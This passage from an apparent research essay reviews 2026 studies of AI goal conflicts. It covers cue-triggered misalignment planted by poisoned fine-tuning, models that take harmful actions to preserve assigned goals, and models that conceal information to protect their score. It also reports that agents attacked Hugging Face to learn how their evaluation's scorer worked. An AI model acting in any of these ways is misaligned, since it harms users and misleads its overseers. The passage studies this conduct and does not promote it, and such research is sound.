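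Some of the violations may not reflect a preference. In one condition, the agents were instructed to write certain test passwords into their code, and a text search counted a violation whenever the passwords were missing. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 left them out increasingly often even without comments arguing against the instruction. A language model that checked the code for deliberate violations did not confirm these cases. Saebo and colleagues suggest that the agents may simply have failed to follow the instruction, which would make this part of the result a capability failure.

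### Bad behaviour that needs a cue

The clearest case of a tendency that depends on the situation comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Earlier work showed that models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, can also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) studied models that seem free of it in ordinary tests.

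In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal. The fine-tuned model gave no harmful answers to eight ordinary questions, but it gave some when the researchers added a reference to the sea. It answered harmfully 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. These questions had nothing to do with recipes, so the model had not just memorised which dishes to poison.

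The effect was larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, fewer than 1% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were harmful. The figure was 22.3% when a system prompt told it to format its answers as Python code, and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with the same prompt.

Shard theory would predict this pattern, because the cues resemble the harmful training examples. It is hard to think of a plausible single goal that calls for harmful advice only when the answer is in Python format, though we could always construct one after the fact. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the models learn "conditional personas", so that a cue makes the model act as a different character. Such a persona would replace the model's usual behaviour for a whole answer, rather than act alongside other tendencies. The published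 rates count each answer only as harmful or not, so we can't tell from them whether the model switches personas or has several tendencies acting at once.

Another experiment suggests that the cue doesn't work through its meaning alone. The researchers fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with a system prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without a system prompt, most copies rarely or never gave Hitler as their name. With the training prompt, they nearly always did. But they also did so at substantial rates when the prompt told them never to adopt unexpected characters. A model whose only goal was to follow its instructions should not have done this. When the prompt told them to be funny when roleplaying, some copies never gave the name Hitler, while others gave it in up to 90% of answers.

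The third reading also explains part of these results. Dubiński and colleagues took the models trained on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful answers. With all 10,000, GPT-4o's rate of harmful answers under the Python prompt fell to 0.41%. This was still about ten times its rate without the prompt, but the further training had removed most of the mixture.

### The same conflict in different formats

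Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether a model resolves a conflict the same way when only the way the conflict is presented changes. In each conflict, the model could preserve a goal only by doing something harmful. The researchers combined 14 goals with 18 harms to make 252 conflicts and presented them to one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

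They first asked it short questions with two possible answers and calculated the log odds of the harmful one. Separately, they had the model compare goals with goals and harms with harms, and fitted one fixed scale of importance and one of severity. Each scale matched the direction of at least 98% of the comparisons. A formula that simply added the two,

log odds of harm = a + b × importance of goal − c × severity of harm,

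explained about 56% of the variation in conflicts held out from the fitting. Giving each goal and harm its own freely fitted number raised this to 81%, and an interaction between goals and harms raised it to 89%. Most of the model's choices in this format therefore fit a single rule that weighs the goal against the harm, as the second reading would suggest.

The choices changed when the researchers put 94 of the conflicts into short fictional stories. On average,

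log odds in the story = −7.53 + 1.10 × log odds in the short question.

If the log odds of harm are 5 in the short question, the model chooses harm more than 99% of the time. In the story, the log odds fall to about −2, and the model chooses harm 12% of the time. If the log odds are 10 in the short question, the model still chooses harm 97% of the time in the story. The story therefore makes the model less likely to choose harm, but it doesn't greatly change which conflicts are most likely to lead to harm. The rank correlation between the two formats was 0.69, so the order changed somewhat, and details in the stories may have changed some of the conflicts themselves.

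The form of the answer also mattered. The table's last column excludes responses that neither did the harm nor refused to do it.

| Format | Harmful action | Neither harm nor refusal | Harmful share of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story, choice between two labels | 37.5% | Not possible | 37.5% |
| Story, answer in a sentence | 47.8% | 8.3% | 52.1% |
| Story, tool call | 73.8% | 13.1% | 84.9% |
| Mailbox that the agent must search | 2.8% | 84% | About 17% |

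The 2.8% figure is little evidence that the agent almost always puts avoiding harm above its goal, because most of the mailbox runs never resolved the conflict. When the researchers opened the relevant messages for the agent, it took the harmful action in 25.4% of runs, and when they also told it that this was the only way to preserve its goal, in 45.3%. A fixed rule that only considers outcomes can't explain why the model chooses harm more often when it responds with a tool call than when it responds with a sentence about the same story. Either the format changes the strength of the model's tendencies, or the model treats a list of tools as a hint about what it should do.

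Two goals can also influence a model at once without either taking over. In an experiment from *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), language models simulated a character called Alpha. Concealing something could preserve Alpha's gains but lower the model's own score. The score shifted the models' preferences about what to report by about 6 percentage points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while Alpha's gains shifted them by 1 and 3 points. The comparison was exploratory and the two stakes were not of comparable size, so it doesn't show which goal the models weight more heavily. A single rule that adds the two values would also produce the same kind of compromise as two separate tendencies.

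### Errors that may serve no goal

So far, each explanation assumes that the agent's actions serve some goal or tendency. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask how often this is true when models make mistakes. They split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers define incoherence as variance divided by error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and rises toward 1 as its mistakes become less consistent.

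For example, on a question with four options, the correct answer A can be written as (1, 0, 0, 0) and B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of an answer is the sum of its squared differences from A, which is 2 for any wrong answer. A model that answers A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time has an average error of 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. Its average answer is (0.4, 0.6, 0, 0), so bias² is 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72, and the remaining 0.48 is variance. The table compares three invented models that each get 40% of their answers right on ten such questions.

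| Behaviour | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A on four questions, always B on six | 1.2 | 0 | 0% |
| On every question, A 40% and B 60% of the time | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| On every question, A 40% and each other option 20% of the time | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |

The first model might have a goal that favours B on some questions, and the second might have two competing tendencies. The third model's mistakes don't suggest that it is pursuing a goal.

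Hägele and colleagues applied this split to models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 samples per question. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Models were more incoherent on tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Difficulty alone does not explain this, because longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, although about as many were correct. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or more incoherent on the hardest ones.

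This matters for mixed results because agents in separating tests often act over many steps. If an agent chooses profit in one run and low emissions in the next, it may have two tendencies, or the difference may be noise that accumulated over many steps. Slips in the maze had a similar effect, but there we assumed that the agent had a goal and sometimes failed to carry it out. A model whose actions show no consistent direction may not have a goal.

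However, high variance doesn't prove that a model has no goal. Hägele and colleagues also trained networks to imitate a procedure that minimises a known function step by step. As the networks became larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers conclude that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps. The measure also requires a correct answer, which may be unclear in a test between two candidate goals. Long tasks don't always lead to inconsistent behaviour either. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days in July 2026 did so mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

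Variance can also hide a consistent response to context. For the science questions, Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt from one sample to the next. Suppose one model always answers A after one set of examples and B after another, while a second model answers A or B at random after either set. If both sets are equally common, each model has a variance of 0.5, even though the first model's answers can be predicted from the examples.

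Repeating each exact prompt would distinguish the two models. The total variance in answers is the average variance within prompts plus the variance between the prompts' average answers. In the first model, all the variance is between prompts, and in the second, it is all within them. The trading and coding experiments would need the same check because the messages or the order of the tasks changed from run to run, so differences between runs don't show whether an agent alternated at random or responded to the text.
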